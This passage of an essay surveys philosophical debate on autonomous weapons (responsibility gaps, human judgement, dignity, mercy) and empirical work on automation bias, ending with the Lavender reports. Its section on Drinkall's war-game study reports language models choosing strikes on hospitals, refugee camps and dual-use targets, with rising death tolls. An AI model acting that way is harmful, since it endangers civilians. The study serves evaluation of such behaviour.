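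The argument does not apply to existing weapons, which Sparrow compares to other long-range weapons that may go astray. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* explains that a robot has "strong" autonomy if it can act for reasons internal to it and in light of its own experience. No public evidence suggests that any fielded weapon has the desires and values of Sparrow's imagined drone. A munition that mistakes a tractor for a tank makes a recognition error, which looks much more like a shell going astray.

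Sparrow recognised that requiring human approval might not remove the problem. He described a fighter pilot whose display shows icons that software has already labelled as friend or foe. If a label is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for the attack. The same doubt applies to a commander who relies on software that combines sensor data.

### Responsibility for the risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the commander does have the control that responsibility requires. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if she gave a certain order and would not occur if she didn't. If she orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a set time, she controls whether it bombs the compound.

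Suppose a commander orders an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. She controls whether people in the region face the risk of an attack by this weapon, but not whether it hits a given lorry, because in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led it to another lorry or to none. Himmelreich concludes that she is responsible for imposing that risk, but not for the particular strike.

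Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but is undeniably responsible for the death. Since commanders usually have better intentions, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain-rescue leader who orders a dangerous attempt to save a climber, in which the climber and one of the rescuers die. The leader must answer for taking the risk, even if taking it was right, but is to blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless.

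Himmelreich's reply to Sparrow's premise about commanders is strong, but it makes the commander responsible only for the danger, when Sparrow wanted someone to be responsible for the death. Other philosophers would hold the commander responsible for the death itself, either by adopting a weaker definition of control or by denying that responsibility requires control. Believers in moral luck, for example, think a person can be responsible for an outcome that was partly due to chance.

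Himmelreich also acknowledges that a commander with enough control might still lack the knowledge that responsibility requires. That problem grows as software spreads through support functions. A commander may not know that her headquarters' data-fusion program sometimes records two vehicles as one, and so may not know what risk she is imposing. The officials who bought and tested the program may know the risk better, though they did not order any strike.

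### Failures that nobody had to prevent

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. They agree that perhaps nobody is fully responsible when a child unexpectedly kills someone in peacetime. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and his lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who isn't competent to use it, just as it is to let a learner drive alone. People who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon would be responsible for its unjust killings in the same way.

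The comparison is less convincing for a weapon that has passed demanding tests, because deploying it might not be negligent. Simpson and Müller accept that such a weapon could kill civilians without anyone being to blame. They compare it to a bridge, which engineers must build to withstand certain loads and floods. If the bridge collapses after rain expected once in 300 years, it may be that nobody is at fault. Similarly, engineers, regulators and commanders are to blame only for the weapon failures they had a moral duty to prevent.

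Simpson and Müller treat a weapon's rate of failure as central to whether anyone did wrong. Matthias had dismissed this kind of reasoning, writing that a statistic about how reliable most lifts are does not rule out a mistake, and so does not help to settle who is responsible.

They then ask whether morality could allow any failures that kill civilians. Reducing total deaths is not enough, because a policy might do that by sacrificing a minority. They illustrate this with policies for a population of 20 million, the first from the philosopher James Lenman.

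| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves 29 lives but makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, whereas the unequal reduction leaves everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble the unequal reduction by removing the risk to the soldiers they replace and lowering the risk to civilians on the other side. They require the risk to those civilians to be lower than it would be from an all-human force and as low as technology allows.

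The comparison assumes that the war would happen anyway. If a government goes to war more readily because its own soldiers are safe, some civilians face an army of robots when they would otherwise have faced no army. Simpson and Müller recognise this as a serious objection that their conditions do not answer. Their argument also leaves part of Sparrow's concern unanswered, because even with a tolerable error rate, some innocent people would die and nobody would be at fault.

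### Responsibility shared among many people

Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine separately, while Miller treats most killing in war as a joint action. Miller describes a drone strike on a man laying a roadside bomb. A soldier reports the man, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each acts believing that the others will do their part towards a shared end. Each is therefore responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the death.

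For autonomous weapons, Miller extends the list of those responsible to politicians, designers and manufacturers who knew, or should have known, that the results could be unpredictable. Himmelreich notes that some philosophers think an organisation can also be responsible, which would add the army or the manufacturer as a whole.

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that Sparrow's account of autonomy would not fit human soldiers either. Sparrow holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. Schieman replies that soldiers pursue the ends of their political community, and that their commanders share responsibility for what they do. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Before the killings, Green had told a chaplain, a psychiatrist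 and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. Green's guilt is beyond doubt, but Schieman also blames the leaders who left him on duty despite overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted to use force lawfully.

A commander who keeps using a weapon after repeated reports that it attacks civilians would be to blame for much the same reason. The case is less helpful when there have been no such warnings. Green could also share the blame, which a machine could not.

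Miller and Schieman both show that Sparrow was wrong to look for one person who carries all the responsibility. But the shares of responsibility may not always add up to what a human killer would have borne. If software replaces the analysts in Miller's example, he does not count the software as a party to the joint action, and the analysts' share does not automatically pass to the operator. A programmer who wrote the code years earlier may not have shared the aim of killing anyone in particular.

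Miller argues that armed forces can design jobs that create new responsibilities. They could make an analyst responsible for confirming every target that the software proposes, so that someone is to blame if the check is careless. This works only if the analyst has the time and information to check well. Miller denies that there is a moral responsibility gap, but he would still prohibit autonomous weapons that no human can override.

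### A machine that only carries out human choices

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that the middle region on which Sparrow's argument depends, where a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not morally responsible for them, is incoherent. In his view, either the weapon really decides and is responsible, or people made the real decisions. He concludes in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), an Oxford Uehiro Centre post based largely on that article, that there are "no killer robots, just us". *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) similarly describes these weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers made.

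This denies that a weapon's autonomy can break the connection between its actions and the people behind it. It fits the rule-based Phalanx gun well. It fits less well when software has learned from thousands of images to recognise a tank, because no programmer chose the combination of shapes and shadows that made it mistake a particular tractor for one. But people chose to train and use the software, so they may still be responsible for the risk in Himmelreich's sense.

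Robillard's charge of incoherence is also open to doubt. A guard dog seems to choose whom to bite, and a ten-year-old certainly makes decisions, but we don't hold the dog responsible at all or the child fully responsible. Robillard could reply that these are not genuine decisions. The disagreement would then be partly about the word "decision", and we would still have to work out which people answer for the harm. Himmelreich quotes a later article in which Sparrow suggested that a machine might have just enough agency, or an imitation of it, to interfere with the "transmission" of the operator's intention.

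### Whether someone must always be to blame

One can also accept that nobody is to blame for some wrongful deaths and still deny that this makes a weapon unacceptable. Matthias gave the example of a Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm while a technician is steering it from Earth. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance. A civilian's death is far graver than the loss of a vehicle, but people also die in accidents that are nobody's fault.

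Sparrow accepts that sometimes no one can be held responsible for a death in war. He objects to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible, so his argument requires such cases to be more than occasional. They may be fairly rare if commanders answer for the risks they take and officials answer for poor testing. How rare would depend on how well armed forces test their weapons and record how they use them.

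Himmelreich is unsure whether responsibility gaps are bad in themselves. He defines a gap as a case in which something that can act but can't be responsible does something nobody is responsible for, although a human who did the same thing would be. Animal attacks can fit this definition, and he asks whether and why such gaps are morally troubling. One difference between a weapon and a wild animal is that an army chooses to use the weapon and can choose another.

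People may want someone to punish even when nobody deserves it. Himmelreich cites the philosopher John Danaher for the term "retribution gap", which describes this desire going unmet when nobody is culpable. The desire is a practical problem for governments and could lead them to punish an operator unfairly, but it does not show that anyone is guilty.

Some of Sparrow's demands can be met without blaming anyone. Investigators can tell a family how the software mistook their car for a military vehicle, and a government can pay compensation and withdraw the weapon. But Sparrow also thinks relatives are entitled to know the reasons of the person responsible for the death. A commander could explain why she accepted the risk of sending the weapon, but she could not give a reason for killing that particular person, because nobody had one.

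## Must a human judge each decision to kill?

A commander can be fully responsible for releasing a weapon that then finds its own targets. Suppose she checks that the villagers have left a valley and orders a loitering munition to search it for enemy tanks for an hour. She is responsible for that order, but she judged only the valley, the hour and the kind of target, not the particular tank the munition struck. So without a further premise, the fact that responsibility can't pass to a machine doesn't show that a human must judge each killing.

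Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, wrote that for each use of force "a human being should decide afresh" (quoted in Heller 2023, *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*). The commander in the valley did not meet this requirement, however careful she was.

One could avoid needing a further premise by denying that she is really responsible. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay published by ICRAC, a group that campaigns for robot arms control, argues that nobody can accept responsibility in advance for attacks in circumstances they can't fully anticipate. But commanders already answer for their soldiers' shots, though they can't foresee every one. The essay also admits that opposition to machines deciding to kill can't be derived from existing law or just war theory, so people must declare it as a new principle.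 It still makes an exception for automatic guns that defend people against incoming missiles.

Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, takes nearly the opposite approach. He wants the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement across the whole process of engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. On that view, the commander may have exercised enough judgement before the launch.

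### The case from fewer mistakes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could come to follow the law of war better than soldiers do. In Schieman's summary, a machine would feel no fear, anger or frustration. Designers could make it more cautious about harming bystanders, give it better sensors and avoid some of the biases that distort human judgement. Because a machine has no life to protect, it can wait in situations where a soldier may shoot first for fear of being killed.

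Heller also cites two estimates of the harm caused by human error. One is that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the other is that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. These figures show a lot of room for improvement, but not that machines would do better. His evidence about machines is weaker. It includes a Chinese company's software that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, roughly as well as people. Image recognition has improved since then, but consumer goods aren't disguised to prevent recognition, as military targets may be.

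He is more convincing about what the law requires. An enemy soldier in uniform is usually a lawful target, even when asleep, and recognising a uniform means recognising an object. Critics often say that a machine can't read a person's intentions, but intentions matter more when fighters wear ordinary clothes or when a soldier may be trying to surrender.

Heyns himself accepted that using machines might even become a duty if they did obey the law better than humans. Protecting one's own soldiers is another reason to use them. The philosopher Bradley Strawser holds that it is wrong to order people to take potentially lethal risks that aren't needed to achieve a good aim. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues more modestly against a ban, without claiming that armed forces should, all things considered, use the weapons.

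Defenders of autonomous weapons also point to older weapons that nobody aims at a particular target. The ICRC had objected that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't apply their intent to each attack. Heller replies that the same is true of the Mark 46 torpedo, which a helicopter crew can drop after a sonar contact and which then seeks any submarine within range. The Cold War CAPTOR mine detected Soviet submarines by sound and fired a torpedo at any that came close enough. Gunners fire barrages across an area, and infantry shoot at a suspected position to see whether anyone shoots back.

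The torpedo and the CAPTOR mine are good precedents for the deep sea, where almost every submarine belongs to a navy. Barrages are a poor precedent for towns, where they kill many civilians. Anti-personnel mines may even count against Heller, since most states have banned them by treaty. But a mine can't tell a soldier from a child, so the main reason for that ban would not apply to a weapon that could. In *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow notes that even mines can be used in marked areas fenced off from civilians. The older weapons therefore show that one human judgement can properly cover many attacks in some places, but not that it can do so everywhere.

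Heller wants to keep some human judgement, but argues that it is better before the battle than during it. He adopts the engineer M. L. Cummings's proposal of "meaningful human certification", in which people choose lawful targets and make sure beforehand that a weapon can attack them properly. They can do this while rested and with time to think, whereas someone who has to approve each shot works under pressure and may fall into automation bias.

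### An invented count of 500 engagements

Suppose human soldiers make 20 wrongful strikes in 500 engagements, and machines make 10 in 500 similar ones. No public data supports a comparison this neat.

Someone who insists on human judgement must either accept ten more wrongful strikes or show that the count leaves out something important. Some critics accept such a trade-off. Heller quotes Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, who wrote that no improvement in the technology could override their objection based on human dignity. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who also object on principle, are more flexible. They wrote in 2015 that reducing civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh their objection. Their example leaves open whether a reduction from 20 wrongful strikes to 10 would be enough.

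Anyone who favours the machines must show that the count is fair. If people and machines were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in sixteen. The machines may also make different mistakes from people. If people would have avoided six of the machines' ten wrongful strikes, switching to machines would prevent sixteen wrongful strikes and cause six new ones. That would be hard to justify if all six hit one group, such as farmers whose tools look like weapons.

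The count also leaves out the danger that governments would go to war more readily, which Simpson and Müller acknowledged. If machines fought twice as often, in 1,000 engagements, the same error rate would produce 20 wrongful strikes and their advantage would disappear. Heller considers the risk of easier wars the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, although he thinks it applies to most modern weapons.

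The totals could also hide differences between places, as in this equally hypothetical breakdown:

| Place | Engagements | Wrongful strikes by people | Wrongful strikes by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| At sea and on open ground | 400 | 14 | 1 |
| In towns | 100 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 500 | 20 | 10 |

Here the machines are better overall but worse in towns. Using machines in the open and people in towns would lead to seven wrongful strikes, fewer than using either everywhere. The argument from better outcomes therefore doesn't support replacing people everywhere just because machines do better on average.

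Bo, in a reply to Heller, rejects the comparison between humans and machines as flawed. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because people decide where a weapon goes and what it may attack, so its record depends partly on their decisions. A careful commander could achieve a much lower error rate than a careless one with the same machine.

### Judgement that no rule can capture

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that machines can't make moral judgements. The philosopher John Danaher sets out their argument in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015). A machine follows instructions, so it could exercise moral judgement only if someone could reduce that judgement to a complete list of principles, which nobody can do.

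The second step draws on the philosopher John McDowell, who thought that mechanically applying any moral code, however subtle, will sometimes seem wrong. Suppose a rule allows a weapon to attack anyone who carries a rifle towards a checkpoint. An old man approaches to hand in a rifle, holding it by the barrel. A programmer could add an exception for rifles held by the barrel, but an attacker could then exploit it, and the programmer would need another rule.

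Danaher objects that a machine doesn't need a list of principles, because it can learn from many examples. Language models have made this objection stronger, since they can often give a sensible answer about a case like the old man's even though nobody wrote a rule for it. Purves and his colleagues could reply that giving the right answer is not the same as judging. That may be true, but their complaint would then be more about why the machine acts as it does than about what it does.

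Even if moral judgement can't be turned into rules, a person may not have to exercise it before every shot. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes a reply by Burri (2018), who argues that a machine need not be a sophisticated moral thinker if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make an attack permissible. For example, a machine might be suitable for hunting submarines even if it can't understand the old man at the checkpoint.

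Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, accept that practical judgement can't be codified, but apply such judgement chiefly to the decision to deploy a machine. They treat it as a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up. They imagine a commander who can cope with the enemy forces mobilising against her, but not with a second front or sabotage in her rear as well. Her more predictable software can't relieve her enough, and her colleagues have no time to spare. If the extra threats arrive, she may hand some of the work to an AI system with reasoning nobody can inspect. She could even give it the full targeting cycle for a limited set of targets, such as incoming missiles and drones.

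The example avoids the hardest question, because nobody is aboard a missile or a drone. Wood and Rebera's test for whether the commander delegated too early is also doubtful. They think she should end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left, since otherwise she could have done more herself. But a commander that exhausted can't deal with a surprise, and exhausted people are often bad at noticing how exhausted they are. Still, Wood and Rebera show that someone can think human judgement irreplaceable and yet let a machine select and engage some targets.

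### Killing for the right reasons

If two soldiers shoot the same lawful target, one to protect his comrades and the other because he hates the target's ethnic group, most people would think worse of the second. Christian writers on just war, including Augustine and Aquinas, cared about soldiers' intentions in killing. Purves and his colleagues argue that a machine can't meet this standard because acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.

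Purves and Jenkins later pointed out a weakness in this argument in a paper with Michael Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They observe that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern with motives would be a reason to replace them with machines. How many soldiers do so is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a great deal between armies and wars.

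The commander also has her own reasons for releasing a munition. People judge a shooting by the shooter's intentions, even though the bullet has none. They could judge the release of a munition in the same way, by asking whether the commander wanted to stop the tanks or to terrorise the people in the valley. Purves and his colleagues would need to explain why her reasons no longer matter once software picks the tank.

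Good motives also matter less to a victim than to the soldier who has them. In the hypothetical count, human soldiers carry out ten more wrongful strikes, and a family whose house is hit by mistake gains little from the soldier's decent intentions. Motives may be a good basis for judging soldiers, but they are a weak reason to choose the less accurate way to fight.

### Dignity

Heyns argued that letting a machine determine whether to use force against someone may treat that person as an object. Skerker and colleagues describe a related argument by the philosopher Peter Asaro, that people write laws for other people to interpret and that due process includes a right to question whether a rule fits the case and to appeal to human understanding. Someone targeted by a machine that applies a rule and fires has no chance to make that appeal.

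The main objection is that most killing in modern war is no different from killing by autonomous weapons. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Heller quotes, thinks conventional warfare can share every feature of autonomous weapons that seems to threaten dignity. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet doesn't know who is below. In "signature strikes", American drone operators killed men whose behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism, without knowing their names. A person hit by an artillery shell can't appeal to the gunner's understanding, and usually can't tell whether a person or a machine chose the target.

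Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, separates two choices that the argument from dignity tends to treat as one. A person makes the larger choice to send a weapon against enemy soldiers, and the machine makes the smaller choice of which of them to attack. Leveringhaus doubts that the smaller choice violates anyone's dignity, because chance often settles it anyway. When a gunner fires a mortar at enemy positions, it may be pure bad luck that one soldier dies and another survives.

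A defender of dignity might answer that the gunner at least understands what it means to live and to die. Leveringhaus replies that NATO pilots who bombed from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war were probably not thinking mainly about the value of life. He concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them does.

A person could consistently think that signature strikes and blind barrages wrong their victims while an aimed shot does not, and object to autonomous weapons for the same reason. But this position would also mean changing much of current warfare, and many of the officials who oppose autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity haven't asked for that.

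It is also unclear what the victims would want. The philosopher MacIntosh suggests that being killed by a person might be worse than being killed by a machine, because the victim would know that the killer could have taken pity and didn't. Other victims might find it unbearable to die without anyone having decided on their death. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) acknowledges that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but defends the intuition that something is wrong with such targeting.

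### Mercy

At Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring sunshine, unaware that they could shoot him. The law allowed them to kill him, but they scared him away instead. An autonomous weapon would have fired if he had matched its target description.

Leveringhaus bases an argument on this freedom not to kill. Soldiers have often failed to attack an enemy even under orders, whereas a machine that has selected a target will carry out its program. Removing people from the moment of attack therefore removes the last chance for anyone to change their mind. He argues that killing can be permissible and still be better avoided, and he does not claim that the German soldier had a right to be spared.

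The sergeant at Anzio thought his men should have shot, because the German could now reveal where their trenches were. Heller agrees that mercy can do harm, since a spared enemy may kill someone later. He also thinks mercy is rare, citing figures showing that about 90 per cent of soldiers in the Vietnam War fired at the enemy. Distant bomber crews and rocket batteries also have few opportunities to show it.

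Leveringhaus accepts much of this. Because mercy isn't owed to enemy soldiers, he allows that saving enough lives could justify giving it up. His argument only raises the standard that autonomous weapons have to meet. The invented count shows why a higher standard is reasonable, since it includes wrongful strikes but leaves out lawful ones that people chose not to make. If the human soldiers also spared 30 enemies whom the machines would have killed, their record would look better. But sparing them might not outweigh ten more wrongful strikes, many of which would hit civilians who had done nothing to make themselves targets.

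A stronger version of the argument is that a soldier can refuse an order to murder civilians. Heller answers that designers could build the law into a machine so that it would never attack anyone it identified as a civilian. Arkin has proposed requiring two people's permission to change these rules. Heller adds that soldiers are much more likely to obey such orders than to refuse them, and cites a list of 20 places where attackers were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

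Both safeguards are weaker than they seem. A government that wanted a massacre could choose both of the people who give permission, or buy machines without the rules. Massacres happen often enough to show that refusal often fails to prevent them, but a government still needs many people to go along with one. With enough autonomous weapons, it would need very few. This is a good reason to fear such weapons in the hands of a murderous government, but a weaker reason to demand that a person judge each attack in an army that already obeys the law.

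### What soldiers owe one another

Skerker and colleagues think the other arguments fail as they stand, but that a better one underlies them. They begin with the widely held view that soldiers on both sides of a war may kill each other if they follow the rules. To explain this, they suppose that people who enlist give up their right not to be killed, but only towards enemy soldiers who fight by the rules, and in return gain permission to attack those soldiers. This arrangement lets each army protect its own people.

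They argue that a soldier can give up the right not to be killed only to someone who can bear duties. Bearing duties requires appreciating the value of human life, which people learn to do by having projects that matter to them and knowing that they will die. A machine has neither such projects nor that knowledge, so a soldier keeps the right not to be killed by it.

Skerker and colleagues deny that the enemy commander can avoid this problem by treating the machine as her tool and relying on her own permission to kill. They compare her to an accountant who has a client's permission to read financial records but may not send them to another firm. Nor can an executive negotiating a deal hand the decision to his seven-year-old daughter. In the same way, a commander may not delegate targeting to a machine that her enemies never authorised, and a soldier wounded by the machine can reasonably resent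 her for doing so. An officer who launches a missile from a distant submarine is different because he does the targeting himself.

On this view, the machines' record in the invented count is much worse than it looks. If all 500 engagements were attacks on people, every strike by the machines would be wrongful, because they had no permission to attack anybody. Only this one of the five arguments clearly explains why greater accuracy would not solve the problem.

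Skerker and colleagues, however, apply their argument only to future machines that follow the law at least as well as people do. They agree that an unsophisticated weapon is merely a means by which a person kills. Their argument therefore seems to allow a commander to use a fairly crude munition that searches for targets, but not one that follows the law much better. Other rules may forbid the crude munition if it is likely to hit civilians, but it would be strange if improving it created a new wrong against enemy soldiers.

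The comparison with the accountant is also open to question. A client could agree to let him use outside help, and soldiers might similarly agree to let enemy officers use machines. Soldiers on both sides would have a reason to agree if machines recognised surrender more reliably than frightened people do. They would be giving permission to the officers, much as a patient consents to a surgeon who uses a robot. They would not need to give it to a machine, which Skerker and colleagues would say nobody can do.

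The paper acknowledges that it is unlikely to persuade philosophers who deny that soldiers on an unjust side may kill at all, and it takes no position on whether its objection outweighs the lives that machines might save.

### A Ranger platoon in Khowst

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a failure of human judgement in combat. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. The force had already taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position, wounding two Rangers, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made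 the decision and was responsible for it.

At first, the story seems to support Arkin. Exhausted people under fire misread what they saw, and every source of information misled the man in charge. Skerker and colleagues would call this an empirical mistake (an error about the facts) rather than a moral mistake (an error about what the facts justify). They expect machines to make fewer empirical mistakes. Ramos agrees that software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions.

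But he thinks it would be wrong to let a machine make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context and social cues to work out which, while a computer compares patterns of pixels with those it has learned, which he does not consider judgement. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in controlled airspace, where there is less ambiguity.

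Ramos's experience gives him authority on what such decisions are like, but a single mistake by people can't show whether machines would make more or fewer. His distinction between places also fits an argument about reliability better than one about principle. If killing by machine violated a soldier's dignity, it would do so on a ship as well as in a street. But the objection might no longer hold if the problem is that machines misread streets and they later learn to read them well. Ramos doubts that more data and computing power will make them reliable enough, because he thinks the limits of AI are structural, but similar predictions about technology have often been wrong in the last few years.

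His position is still sensible for now. If real results looked like those in the invented table, his policy would save the most lives, and people could adopt it without settling the arguments about dignity or respect.

### Would the same arguments protect triage?

Suppose an evacuation robot has room for one of two wounded soldiers, and triage software ranks them by how urgently they need treatment. The soldier left behind may die, although leaving him is not an attack. If a human must judge each decision to kill, must a human also judge which soldier to evacuate?

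The argument that no rule can capture moral judgement also applies here. A medic may notice that a quiet patient is getting worse, or that one of the two could survive the wait if a comrade stayed with him. Wood and Rebera say that their reasoning extends to medicine, with changes to suit the field. Asaro's concern about rules that nobody can question applies too, since a wounded soldier would want to tell someone why the ranking is wrong. These arguments can't mark a moral boundary between support functions and targeting, because if they rule out letting machines choose targets, they also count against letting software alone decide which casualty to move first.

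The argument from respect among soldiers does distinguish killing from medical triage, because it concerns permission to kill an enemy, which a medic sorting patients doesn't use. The argument from mercy also distinguishes them, though less clearly. Sparing an enemy means not doing harm, but a medic who moves one patient up the list out of pity moves another down.

Triage also differs from targeting in that it is meant to benefit the people it sorts. A soldier who doesn't yet know whether he will be wounded has good reason to want whichever method saves the most lives, even if it is software. An enemy soldier has no such reason to welcome a weapon that is better at finding him. A civilian living near the fighting is more like a patient in triage, because a more accurate weapon makes her safer. The case for accepting machines because of their results is therefore strongest for triage and for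 protecting civilians, and weakest for what an army owes the soldiers it is trying to kill.

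## Do humans who approve machine recommendations exercise judgement?

An officer who approves a machine's recommendation may have judged the attack or merely pressed a button, and a log of approvals doesn't show which. Experiments suggest that people often follow automated advice even when it is bad, and that they feel less responsible when they have no real choice. There is less evidence from war, and it is more disputed. In the best-documented recent case, an American strike on an Iranian school, the people reviewing the target seem to have lacked both time and current information.

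### One button or six

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. Six actions then appeared on the screen, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. One group could choose from all six. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

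Participants left with only one action chose faster and more accurately than those with two, four or six, and they felt less morally responsible for a crash. The other three groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures, so two options were enough to preserve the sense of responsibility, as far as this experiment could detect.

The gain in accuracy isn't evidence of better judgement, because Faas and colleagues measured accuracy on the first nine flights, when the AI always left the correct action available. A participant left with one button could choose correctly just by pressing it. The experiment doesn't test whether people notice a bad recommendation, which is what matters most in targeting.

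Faas and colleagues rigged the tenth flight so that every action would crash the drone. Participants with two or more buttons still felt more responsible than those with one. Their sense of responsibility probably depended more on appearing to have a choice than on being able to prevent the crash. A designer could exploit this by adding a second button that does nothing useful, and the researchers warn against such "pseudo-choices". Participants with one button felt less responsible but did not hold the AI's developer more responsible than the other groups did, so some of the felt responsibility was lost.

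The participants were members of the public recruited online, and no real drone was at risk. A trained officer who expects to answer to an inquiry might feel responsible even with a single button. Participants also reported how responsible they felt, which can differ from how responsible they were, since a careless officer might feel no responsibility and still be to blame.

This task also differs from targeting in what a rejection achieves. The delivery drone needed somebody to act, so rejecting every option could not save it, and participants rejected every option in less than 2 per cent of decisions. An officer who rejects a proposed strike prevents it. A screen with only "approve" and "reject" therefore offers a more meaningful choice than the one-button condition did, provided that superiors accept rejections.

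### Following advice about friend and foe

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after seeing a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

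Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time, so their results can't show what effect training has on a person. It would be worrying if a short training course moved soldiers from the first group into the second.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a task closer to the decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). In two experiments, more than 500 participants in total classified images as showing enemies or civilians and decided whether to attack. A robot or an on-screen character then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, most participants changed their minds, and their accuracy fell substantially.

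The experiment is troubling because participants could not tell that the random advice they received was worthless. No army would knowingly field a system that gives random advice, and following good advice makes people more accurate. But someone who defers equally to good and bad recommendations is not checking them, however often the system is right.

The 2026 drone experiment doesn't change these estimates, because its AI never gave bad advice on the flights used to measure accuracy. None of the three studies tested soldiers working with a language model that gives fluent reasons for its recommendations. Such reasons could help an officer find a mistake or make it more persuasive.

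### What language models recommended in a simulated war

How much an approver has to catch depends on what the software proposes. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises, 30 with each of three language models. In each run, one model played all six governments over 14 turns. Each government chose three actions a turn from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The menu included purely civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge and a power station.

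| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per run (95 per cent interval) | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

Each run had 252 actions (six governments taking three actions on each of 14 turns), so even with LLaMA-3.1, little more than 1 per cent of actions were directed at civilian targets. That is still alarming, because the law forbids all deliberate attacks on civilian objects. The only statistically reliable difference in the average number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

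The models also chose strikes with higher expected death tolls as a crisis went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on three historical attacks, from 5 for a bridge on a supply route to 221 for a residential city. The average toll per strike on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The figures can be used to compare models and turns, but they are too rough to predict real casualties.

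A human approver would probably stop most of the strikes on hospitals, since the menu listed the target as a civilian hospital. Strikes on dual-use targets would be harder to review, and there were at least four times as many of them. Whether it is lawful to bomb a railway station depends on who is using it that day and how many civilians are inside, so an approver could not judge the strike from the label alone.

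Drinkall compared the models with one another and not with human officers, so the results don't show that people would have done better. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. There seem to be no public results on this test for their successors, which might do much better or fail in less obvious ways.

### Twenty seconds for a name

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

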